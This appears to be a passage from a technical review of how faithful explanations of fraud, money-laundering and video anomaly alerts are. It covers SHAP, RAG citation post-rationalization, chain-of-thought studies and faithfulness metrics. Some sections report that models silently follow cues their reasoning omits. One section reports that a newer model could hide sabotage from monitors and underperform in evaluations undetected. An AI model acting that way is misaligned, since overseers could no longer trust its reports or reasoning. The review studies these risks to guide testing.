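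This is good evidence, but only for one attack on one computer. Dhanuka and Rastogi did not compare their chosen links with randomly chosen ones. They also found that small changes in the starting point produced different sets of links where the graph contained redundant routes. One of their methods averages over many possible sets to reduce this problem, but the analyst's report leaves out the uncertainty that the method calculates.

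After the attack, KAIROS also flagged some harmless but rare events, and PROVEX correctly identified the unusual links behind these false alerts. But an explanation's wording can go beyond what the model's input supports, as with the stock phrases in signal breakdowns. Dhanuka and Rastogi imagine a dashboard that describes one link as an external connection by a process with "escalated privileges". Deleting the link can show that the connection mattered, but not that the privileges did.

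### Are laundering paths faithful or just familiar?

Investigators describe laundering as a route that money takes, for example from one account to many others and then back together elsewhere. Na, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, argue that SHAP cannot express such patterns. Their SHAP breakdown of a cryptocurrency detector ranked the value, year and day of the week among the most important features. A high value could indicate a legitimate transfer by a rich customer, a theft, or layering (moving money through a series of transactions to hide its origin). They conclude that an explanation should show the whole suspicious path instead of separate features.

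Na and colleagues' complaint about the display is fair, but the breakdown may have been accurate. The detector they explained was a tree model that used raw transaction features and did not explicitly model the links between transactions. If it relied on the value and the date, a faithful explanation had to list them. A drawing of money spreading through ten accounts would have looked more like laundering, but it would have described something the model had not received. If developers gave the model a feature such as "number of recipients within an hour of a deposit", SHAP could assign it a share of the score. The Shapley formula can also divide a score among the payments in a graph instead of among features. So SHAP's usual feature list shows sequences poorly, but Na and colleagues go too far in calling the method fundamentally unable to represent relational patterns.

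Their alternative has a different kind of path from the one an investigator would draw. A language model first labels each transaction with a type of anomaly, a family of subtypes, a subtype and some keywords. The path runs through these labels, from the general type down to the keywords, and not from account to account. The software then picks the path with the highest value of

λ₁ × similarity(transaction, path) + λ₂ × similarity(related news, path)

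where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The detector's score appears nowhere in this formula. A path can therefore win because it resembles the transaction and the news, even if the detector would have given the same score without it.

Na and colleagues call these explanations causal, and there is some indirect evidence connecting them to the detector's results. The full detector receives a numerical summary of the labels, and adding the labels and news context improved its results considerably. This shows that the added information helped across the whole dataset, but not that the chosen path explains any particular alert. To test that, they could remove the labels on the path, run the detector again, and compare the change in score with the change from removing other labels. Even if the score fell, the analyst would learn only that the detector had relied on a label from a language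 model, not why the language model chose it.

They also asked 24 professionals to compare a feature-based explanation with a path-based one for two cases. The professionals rated the path-based version higher for trust, usefulness and clarity. But the path-based version was a written rationale with added expert knowledge and context, while the feature-based one summarised transaction attributes, so the preference may not have come from the path. The study measured perceptions, not whether anyone judged the alerts more accurately. The ratings are evidence that the paths are plausible, but they don't show that the model relied on them. A match with a known laundering pattern doesn't show this either, since the model may have relied on another part of the graph.

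### Correct citations that the model did not use

A language model that writes about an alert usually gets its references through retrieval, in which software searches the bank's files for relevant documents and adds them, with labels, to the model's input. The model then cites the labels in its answer. However, it can also write the answer from what it learned in training and cite whichever document agrees.

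Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document was also retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. These conditions are close to the three tests above. In their example, a model already has the answer "Berlin" from training and cites a document saying that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A reader sees the same citation whether or not the model used the document. When software finds sources only after the model has finished writing, the citations cannot be faithful.

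One experiment tested whether a model cites a document because its words match those in the answer. Researchers gave Command R+, a language model trained to answer with citations, questions with five retrieved documents each. They then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words), onto the end of another document and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if it had previously been cited for something else.

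These percentages lack a control, so the model might have cited some of the altered documents even without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and also ran each case without the added words for comparison. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

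For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the added words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on web text. The control rate for these passages was zero, because removing the words restored the original input. The control mattered much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these in 79% to 90% of cases after the change, but it had cited all of them before, so those rates don't measure the effect of the added words. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the same statement, the effect was 11% to 20%.

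The difference between 57% and 15% shows how much the result depends on the set-up. The two studies used different models, prompts and counting rules, so the difference isn't evidence that models have improved. Three versions of a model trained with rewards for correct answers had about the same problem as the original, and one was slightly worse on web text. The experiment could reliably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points.

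Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the cartoon passage did contain the words after the change, so the model may just have been following its instruction to answer from the passages. The moved citations show that matching words can determine where a citation points, but they don't prove that the model never used the original source.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researcher takes a value from the model's answer, replaces it with a false one everywhere it appears in the retrieved passages, including their titles, and runs the model again. If the answer changes to the false value, the model used the passages, but if it keeps the old value, the model relied on memory. The test excludes values that appear in the question, because the model could have copied them from there.

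A bank could do the same with the importer's alert by changing the foreign transfer from £47,000 to £61,000 in every retrieved record. The model is unlikely to have learned the amount of a private transfer in training, but it may have copied the figure from the alert's summary and then cited the ledger. References to policy documents are more likely to be post-rationalized. A model was probably trained on many descriptions of laundering, so it could call the importer's payments suspicious without using the bank's policy, then cite the policy because it supports that conclusion.

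### A triage system that removes its own evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (April 2026) at least partly applies all three tests to money-laundering alerts. For each alert, software collects policy documents, customer details, the reason for the alert, transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It gives its reasons with citations and lists contradicting or missing evidence separately. A checking program looks for invented references and wrong amounts or dates, and sends faulty answers back for correction.

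The system then makes small changes to the facts, such as lowering one payer's risk rating, to see whether the recommendation and reasons change accordingly. It also removes cited records and reruns the language model.

The main dataset, SynthAML, contains over 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of a real bank's data. The AMLSim simulator provided more cases with known laundering patterns. The public data mostly separate cases only into suspicious and normal, so the researchers had to define the "monitor" category themselves. They trained on earlier alerts and tested on later ones where dates were available. They compared the language-model system with fixed rules, decision trees, a graph neural network and simpler versions of itself.

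| System | Precision of escalations | Share of suspicious alerts escalated | Cited records exist | Cited records contain the details | Passes removal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| Decision trees | 0.42 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| Graph neural network | 0.46 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With retrieval | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
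| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Retrieval made the largest difference to whether the cited records existed. Even at a rate of 0.98, if each alert had ten references and errors were independent, about 18% of alerts would contain at least one invented reference. The existence test also requires records to be quoted correctly. The rate of wrong amounts, dates and similar details fell from 0.11 for the language model alone to 0.03 for the full system.

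The support figure of 0.88 comes from checking whether the cited record contains the names and numbers in the sentence, which is a weaker check than a reviewer would make. "The customer sent £47,000 abroad to hide its origin" would pass if the record showed a £47,000 transfer, even if it contained no evidence that the customer was hiding the money's origin.

The removal check gives some evidence of whether the model relied on a record, but it combines two measures. A system does well if it stops citing the deleted record and adjusts its reasons or recommendation in the expected direction. The first is very easy because the record is no longer there to cite, and a model can drop the sentence about it while still recommending escalation. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing evidence in generated answers, has a similar weakness. It counts a document as influential if removing it changes either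 the answer or the pattern of citations, and removing a cited document almost always changes the pattern.

The altered-facts check uses a separate set of rules or a small scoring model, not the language model, to decide whether a change would reverse the outcome. The reported success rate of 0.58 therefore partly reflects how those rules or that scoring model behave. None of the checks tests why the bank's original monitoring system raised the alert.

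The numbers also warrant caution because the paper doesn't name the language models or give the number of alerts behind each figure, and the section it cites for the counterfactual procedure is missing. A clearer test would count only changes in the recommendation or its stated confidence, and would compare removing a cited record with removing an uncited record of the same kind. If both removals changed the recommendation equally often, the analyst couldn't tell from the citations which records the model had relied on.

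## Can a language model's written account of an alert be trusted?

Two very different systems could have produced the written explanation that the £4,800 payment involved an unfamiliar phone and a third party taking over the account.

A language model can explain a payment alert as a narrator or as a judge. A narrator describes a decision it had no part in. A fraud model scores the payment, a method such as SHAP divides the score among the signals, and the language model turns the resulting list into prose, usually without receiving any other information. A judge reads the case file, decides whether the payment is fraud and gives reasons for its own decision. In either role, a sentence that gives the phone as a reason is faithful if the model that made the decision relied on the phone. That model is the fraud model when the language model is a narrator, and the language model itself when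 it is a judge.

| Error | In a narrator's account | In a judge's account |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | The breakdown credits the new phone, but the score came mostly from the receiving account | There is no separate breakdown, so the stated reasons are the only attribution |
| Wrong translation | "Age of account −0.06" becomes "the age of the account adds to the concern" | The model mistakes a refund for a payment |
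| Added motive or context | "A third party has taken over the account", though no feature measures who is holding the phone | "A caller probably deceived the customer", though the file contains no record of a call |
| Reasons invented after the judgement | Because the payment has already been flagged, the model describes harmless signals as suspicious | An old "high risk" note in the file settles the decision, and the model writes about the phone |

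When a language model only turns a list of reasons into prose, a bank can catch errors by comparing the prose with the list. The bank has no such list when the model judges the alert itself, so researchers test the model's stated reasons by experiment.

### A money-mule pipeline in live use

Researchers at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, describe a working narrator in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. The detector behind it is an ensemble of decision trees that looks for money mules using 280 features per customer, such as the number of open accounts and last week's activity compared with the past six months. Its training data included 1,680 known mules, identified through police seizure orders or by the bank's investigators, and 496 customers the investigators had cleared. The team added unlabelled customers until there were five non-mules for every mule. The scores determine which customers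 analysts investigate, so the team recalibrated them with Platt scaling. In the range that produces alerts, the expected calibration error was 0.021, so a score of 0.90 means roughly a 90% chance that the customer is a mule.

Three analysts can investigate about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases the detector scores each week. In a test on past cases with the threshold at 0.80, precision was 91% and the detector caught 82% of the mules. The 82% covers only reviewed cases, so it leaves out any mules nobody noticed.

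In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of 302 alerts a month, compared with 61% of 211 under the old rules. That is about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129, and 33 false alerts instead of 82. These counts are approximate because the paper also reports 100 reviewed cases a week in December 2025, or 400 over four weeks.

The language model receives the ten largest TreeSHAP contributions, along with each feature's meaning, the customer's value, and the median and 90th percentile across all cases. It returns a list of red flags with reasons and the names of the features that support them. The team instructs it to cite only those ten features and not to speculate. Because the team asks for red flags, the output has no obvious place for signals in the customer's favour.

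The team had first shown analysts charts of the contributions, but the analysts found them slow to interpret. They preferred the prose, partly because it drew their attention to signs other than payments that they didn't usually monitor.

To choose a narrator, evaluators who didn't know which model had written each account rated three models on 20 alerts, from 1 to 5.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
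|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with known mule patterns | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Ready for use | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B. The most common errors across the three models were exaggerating contributions, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading ratios of incoming to outgoing money.

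These ratings test faithfulness only in part. Factual accuracy compares the prose with the data the narrator received, so it can expose errors in putting that data into words but not errors in the score breakdown the narrator was given. Completeness rewards the narrator especially for mentioning values above the 90th percentile, whether or not they raised the score. A good fit with known mule patterns shows only that an account is plausible. About one live alert in nine is false, but all 20 alerts in the test concerned confirmed mules, so the test doesn't show whether the narrator makes innocent customers sound guilty.

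People can also make mistakes when they put feature contributions into words. The paper reports that low transaction activity and small incoming amounts have negative contributions, and concludes that inactivity is a stronger sign of a mule account. But a negative contribution lowers the score, so the reported result implies the opposite.

### One narrative, sentence by sentence

The paper prints two of the system's narratives, both about customers whom analysts confirmed as mules. The first has six sentences.

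| Sentence, shortened | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Activity over the past 7 days is high compared with the past 180, and the 7-day total is also high. | Two features that an analyst can check against the account |
| This "suggests a recent increase in activity that could be suspicious". | The same two features, plus a judgement. A bonus or a house purchase could produce the same increase. |
| The customer has five open accounts, and "the entity has been around" for over 32 years. | The number of accounts is easy to check. The 32 years could refer to several things. |
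| This could indicate "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". | Nothing in the data measures intention. |
| The latest account is fairly new, which "could indicate a sudden increase in account activity". | The opening date is a fact, but opening an account doesn't show that transactions increased. |
| Combined with the recent surge, this "could be a red flag". | Separate contributions can't show that the detector combined these signals. |

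The 32 years may be a serious mistranslation. The detector's most influential feature across customers is the number of days since the customer's birth. If the figure comes from that feature, the customer is 32 years old, and the narrator has presented a person's age as the age of an "entity". The "established accounts" in the next sentence would then have no basis. Since older customers tended to get higher scores, an age of 32 might even have lowered this customer's score. The figure could also come from another feature, the length of the customer's relationship with the bank. The paper doesn't publish the feature contributions for this case, which could show where the figure came from.

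The other narrative gives a "relatively low total transaction value" as one of its reasons for suspicion, although the paper reports that low activity generally lowers the score. The low value may have raised the score for this customer, but the analyst can't tell from the narrative whether it did.

The analyst's confirmation doesn't resolve any of these doubts, because the analyst confirmed only that the customer is a mule. That would be true even if the narrative had cited entirely different signals. If the narrator attached the same six sentences to every alert, and 89% of alerts were true, analysts would still confirm 89% of them. The confirmation rate measures the detector's precision. To test the narrative, someone would have to compare each sentence with the list of contributions, and then test the list against the detector.

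The narratives may also have affected the confirmation rate. Analysts read them before deciding, so a persuasive account could have led them to confirm a doubtful case. The bank could measure this by withholding the narratives from a random share of alerts.

### Drafting reports for the authorities

A US financial institution that finds suspicious activity must file a report with FinCEN, the government's financial crime agency, normally within 30 days. The report includes a written account of who did what, when, where and how. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes.

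Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system that drafts these reports. They had first given raw case data to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which worked reasonably well on simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions and transactions even when instructed not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts used up all the time saved.

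Co-Investigator AI divides the work among several programs, or agents. After software masks sensitive data, tree-based models rank the likely types of crime. A planning agent then calls on specialist agents that look for signs such as unusually frequent payments, risky countries or inconsistent locations. Another agent searches the news and sanctions lists. A language model writes the draft from these findings, and a human investigator edits it. The language model both reports what the other programs found and reasons about what the findings mean.

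A validation agent checks each draft as soon as it is finished. It compares the draft's amounts, dates, places and identities with the original records, and its risks with the specialist agents' findings. It also checks the draft against reporting rules and previously approved reports. The comparison with the original records is the most valuable because it can expose an invented transaction. If a specialist agent makes an error, comparing the draft with that agent's findings won't reveal it. For example, if the location agent mistakes a customer's private network connection for a trip abroad, the draft will repeat the mistake and still match the finding.

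Before deployment, the developers also score drafts against reports that investigators wrote. They check that the introduction has the right dates, amounts and people. They use another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to measure how similar the body of the draft is in meaning to the body of the investigator's report. Similarity is a weak test for invented details. "He sent the money to a supplier" and "he sent the money to a relative" are close in meaning, but the difference could determine whether the transfer is suspicious.

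In the published evaluation, six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52, which the paper reports as 70%. Efficiency averaged 3.06, which it reports as a time saving of "around 61%". The paper reports no measured times. The 61% is the average rating divided by five, so even the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. The location agent's "perfect accuracy" is also an average rating, 5.00, rather than a count of correct detections.

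Naik and colleagues don't report how many drafts the investigators rated or how often the finished drafts contained invented facts. The rate of invented facts is the most important missing number, because such errors were a main reason for building the system and the customer can't correct a report that the bank must keep secret from them.

### Testing a judge's stated reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out something that influenced the model's decision, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that decision.

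Researchers test whether a model's account is faithful by adding a cue to the input. Suppose a model reads the £4,800 case and answers "fraud". They run it again with one added line, "a senior analyst thinks this payment is fine", and it answers "legitimate". If the answer changes consistently over repeated runs, the added line must have caused the change. If the model's reasoning mentions only the customer's long history with the bank, the model has left out what changed its decision. The test can reveal this kind of omission, but it can't show that an account is complete, because a model that mentions the added line may still leave out other influences.

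*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that rearranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose "A" for the next question too, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

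*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that such hints are often too simple to require any written reasoning. A model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, but it may need to write down its steps to use a complicated hint, and those steps are more likely to mention the hint.

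How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single disclosure rate therefore can't describe a model. An earlier analyst's verdict in a case file is usually a helpful hint, so if this result carries over to fraud cases, a model judging the case might follow the verdict without mentioning it.

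A more recent experiment is closer to how a fraud judge works, because it varies where the cue comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 openly available models on 5,000 prompts with cues about a person's preferences, such as political leaning. Some cues were in the user's message, and others came through a tool, which is software the model calls to fetch information such as emails or notes. Some cues stated the preference outright, while others required the model to infer it from data such as browsing history.

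They then counted how often the reasoning for answers that followed the preference included an explicit decision to do so. For all 15 models, this happened less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The first gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

They also calculated how often a model followed the cue without saying so:

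silent use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the decision, silent use is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers. Every model used the cue silently more often when it came through a tool. This matters for alerts because a judge typically gets customer notes, past cases and transaction histories through tools.

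The experiment doesn't prove that the cue caused each answer. Gema and colleagues removed cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining answers could have matched the cue by chance. They used a language model to classify the reasoning. A second classifier labeled more decisions as stated for every model tested, though the main pattern remained. The topics were politics, ethics and matters of expertise, not fraud.

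Simple instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. Asking the models to attribute information to its source reduced the difference between the two channels for seven of the 15 models, but for some, this was partly because they more often used cues in the user's message without saying so. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 percentage points.

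A bank could run its own version of this test on closed cases by adding "the relationship manager considers this customer low risk" to the notes that a tool returns, then comparing the decisions and reasons with and without that line. It should test both the chain of thought and the account that reviewers will read, since the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in openly available reasoning models.

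More capable models don't necessarily disclose more. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well an observer can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. Astra was better at controlling what appeared in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

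The most worrying results came mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could sometimes hide sabotage, and it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests indicated that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. These results don't show that Astra would misstate its reasons for flagging a payment, but a bank that has tested a judge's stated reasons should repeat the tests when it switches to a newer model.

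### Descriptions of video alerts

In camera surveillance, one model often raises the alert and a different one writes the description. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) describes a system in which a small detector continuously analyzes the video. When the detector's score passes a threshold, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, describes the scene. Another model, CLIP, classifies the event and produces a heat map of the relevant parts of the image.

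Keeping the large model out of the detection stage avoids the delay and expense of running it on every camera, and keeps its biases out of the decision to raise an alert. But none of the three explanations shows how the detector reached its score. The heat map, for example, shows which parts of the image influenced CLIP's match between the picture and a description.

A system that produces both a score and a description may still generate them through separate branches. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, gave one such system, Holmes-VAU, a video of a robbery and instructed it to ignore one of the people. The description changed, but the anomaly score stayed nearly the same. The new description also mentioned that person despite the instruction. This is a single example, but they say that separate branches are usual in such systems.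 They also cite research by Liu and Ma showing that video detectors can rely on the background instead of the event. A detector might flag a robbery because of the shop interior, while the description correctly focuses on a man with a knife.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, measured how readily a model justifies a verdict it didn't choose. They made the model's answer begin with the opposite of its own decision, for example "abnormal" for a clip it had judged normal, and let it write an explanation. Another language model then judged whether the explanation defended the forced verdict.

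| System | Explanation agrees with the system's own decision | Explanation defends a forced, opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier and caption writer | 43.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without further training | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Huang and colleagues' training | 91.4% | 36.7% |

A second language model gave similar figures. The separate caption writer's 94.4% suggests a risk for systems that call a describing model only after an alert. If the prompt presents the clip as an anomaly, every false alert can lead the model to find something wrong with a normal scene. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the untrained model mistook a basketball player sitting on the floor for an injured person.

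The training adjusted a small part of the model so that its verdict made better use of what it had already detected in the video. This made the explanations more consistent with the decisions, but doesn't prove they are faithful. A model could raise an alert because of the background and still describe a fight, which would be consistent with the alert.

*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) uses a related test that adds a false object or place to the prompt and checks whether the model corrects it or invents a reason to support it. A security operator could make the same kind of error by accident by asking "what is he doing with the gun?" when there is no gun.

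*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) counts invented details in explanations from models that judge whether an image and its accompanying text are harmful. A language model extracts the factual statements from each explanation, leaving out opinions and hypotheticals, and a verifier checks each statement against the image. For example, if the explanation says "a teenager outside a school is pointing a pistol at a friend" but the image shows a teenager outside a school holding a bag of crisps, the setting is supported, but the pistol and the pointing are invented. The paper separately counts explanations that describe the image correctly but give the wrong reason for calling it harmful or harmless. Both measures test whether an explanation is true of the case, not whether the model relied on it.

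Evaluations of video explanations often use less direct measures, since two standard collections of surveillance and violence videos, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, have no reference explanations. *LATERN* (2026) asked people which of several explanations described the event better while staying true to what was visible. It also measured the length of the explanations and tested whether another language model could guess the type of event from the text alone. The guessing test can favor invented details, because an explanation that wrongly mentions a pistol makes "robbery" easier to guess than an accurate one that mentions only a dark object.

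## How can the faithfulness of an explanation be measured?

Several tests in the previous sections change the input, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Researchers have turned this procedure into formal measures, which let them compare explanation methods across thousands of cases. These measures are based on slightly different interpretations of what an explanation means, so the same explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

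### Three measures on one payment

The two-signal payment model scores a large payment to a new payee at 0.90. The score would be 0.15 if the payee were known, 0.10 if the amount were usual, and 0.05 if both were true. The Shapley breakdown attributes 0.40 to the new payee and 0.45 to the large amount.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats these shares as predictions. Removing a signal, here by replacing it with its ordinary value, should lower the score by that signal's share. Removing several should lower it by the sum of their shares. Write *s*(*x*) for the score of the alert, *R* for the group of removed signals and φ(*R*) for the sum of their shares:

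infidelity = average over *R* of [ φ(*R*) − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*) ) ]²

Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation. According to the explanation, removing the payee should lower the score by 0.40, but it lowers it by 0.75, so the squared error is 0.35², or 0.1225. Removing the amount should lower the score by 0.45 but lowers it by 0.80, which gives 0.1225 again. Removing both lowers it by the predicted 0.85, so the error is zero. If the three removals are equally likely, infidelity is 0.245 / 3, or about 0.082.

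This number means little alone, but it allows a comparison with the other breakdowns of the same alert.

| Breakdown (payee, amount) | Error, payee removed | Error, amount removed | Error, both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (0.40, 0.45) | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.082 |
| LIME coefficients (0.517, 0.567) | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Drop when each signal goes alone (0.75, 0.80) | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.163 |

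LIME does best here, and no other pair of values would do better, but which method does best depends largely on which removals the tester chooses. If the tester removes only one signal at a time, the drops in the last row are perfect. If the tester always removes both together, the Shapley values are perfect.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, apply to explanations that name signals without giving weights. With *R* now standing for the named signals:

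comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score drops a lot when the signals it names are removed. It should also have low sufficiency, meaning that the score drops little when only those signals are kept.

Suppose the alert's explanation lists only the large amount. Removing the amount lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.80, which is good. Keeping only the amount lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.15, so sufficiency is 0.75, which is bad. The large amount was therefore necessary for the alert but not enough to raise it alone.

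A different model might give 0.90 whenever at least one of the two signals is present. An explanation that names only the amount would then have a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the amount alone is enough to produce 0.90. Its comprehensiveness would also be 0, the worst result, because the new payee keeps the score at 0.90 when the amount changes. A supplier who publishes only one of these measures can hide a failure on the other.

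### Why the measures disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega construct a case in which each of the three measures ranks a different explanation first. Their model has four signals and gives the case a score of 20 points. Removing the signals one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. They compute infidelity using only these single removals, and the other two measures using the two signals with the largest shares.

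| Shares of signals 1 to 4 | Top two signals | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The breakdown in the top row exactly predicts how the score changes when any one signal is removed, but with its two leading signals alone, the case scores only 1 point out of 20. The model isn't erratic, since adding a signal never lowers its score.

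Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three measures is the correct one in general. Requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately doesn't settle what the explanation says about the model. A list of signals could mean that the score depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. In their framework, anyone who measures faithfulness makes three choices:

- Comparisons: which altered versions of the case to run through the model.
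- Assessment: what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- Aggregation: how to combine the results into one number, for example as an average or a correlation.

They rewrite eight existing measures in these terms. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation check whether the shares predict changes in the score. Comprehensiveness and two others check whether disturbing the named signals moves the score. The remaining three, including sufficiency, check whether the named signals keep the score high or whether the other signals make no difference. Some measures differ in only one choice. For instance, the "area over the perturbation curve" assesses each removal as comprehensiveness does, but averages over increasingly long lists of signals.

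The reasons for a choice have to come from the setting, and Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Explanatory reasons concern the form of the explanation and what it explains. Institutional reasons come from the rules about what an organisation must disclose, and normative reasons come from the purpose of the disclosure.

The most useful measure for a fraud alert's explanation can depend on the task. For an analyst checking whether a payee is really new, it is comprehensiveness, calculated for that signal alone. For a colleague who reads the closed case later, it is sufficiency, because the colleague needs enough signals to see why the system raised the alert.

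### Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Lenders have to state the principal reasons, but they need not describe how or why each factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2023 circular on complex models, but the regulation still requires accurate reasons.

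The procedure they examine comes from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. It groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their log-odds among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

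Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure is equivalent to ranking notices by a form of faithfulness correlation. The measure replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A notice ranks highly if the score falls most when the replaced group contains many of the factors it names. Writing the procedure as a measure reveals two choices that the bank has to defend.

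One choice is the reference profile, against which the refused applicant is compared. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, so the natural comparison is with someone who barely passed. An applicant who wants to qualify next time also learns more from that comparison than from one with an excellent borrower. The official commentary partly supports this choice, since one of its example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, though another uses all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a profile near the pass mark, but the illustration of it used a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

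Deciding how to treat factors that work together is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the credit use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

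The measures from the payment example also rank explanations differently here. The four factors together add 9.5. Naming the missed payments and the inquiries gives a comprehensiveness of 5.5 and a sufficiency of 4. Naming credit use and the missed payments gives a better comprehensiveness of 7, because the whole joint effect disappears without credit use, but a worse sufficiency of 6.5.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If the model applies one penalty whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open which ranking a lender should use. They conclude only that a lender who uses Shapley shares has to explain why dividing responsibility should decide what an applicant is told. A fraud team can avoid this problem more easily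 because its analysts can read a combined line, such as "large payment to a new payee", with one value for the pair.

### When removing a signal creates an impossible case

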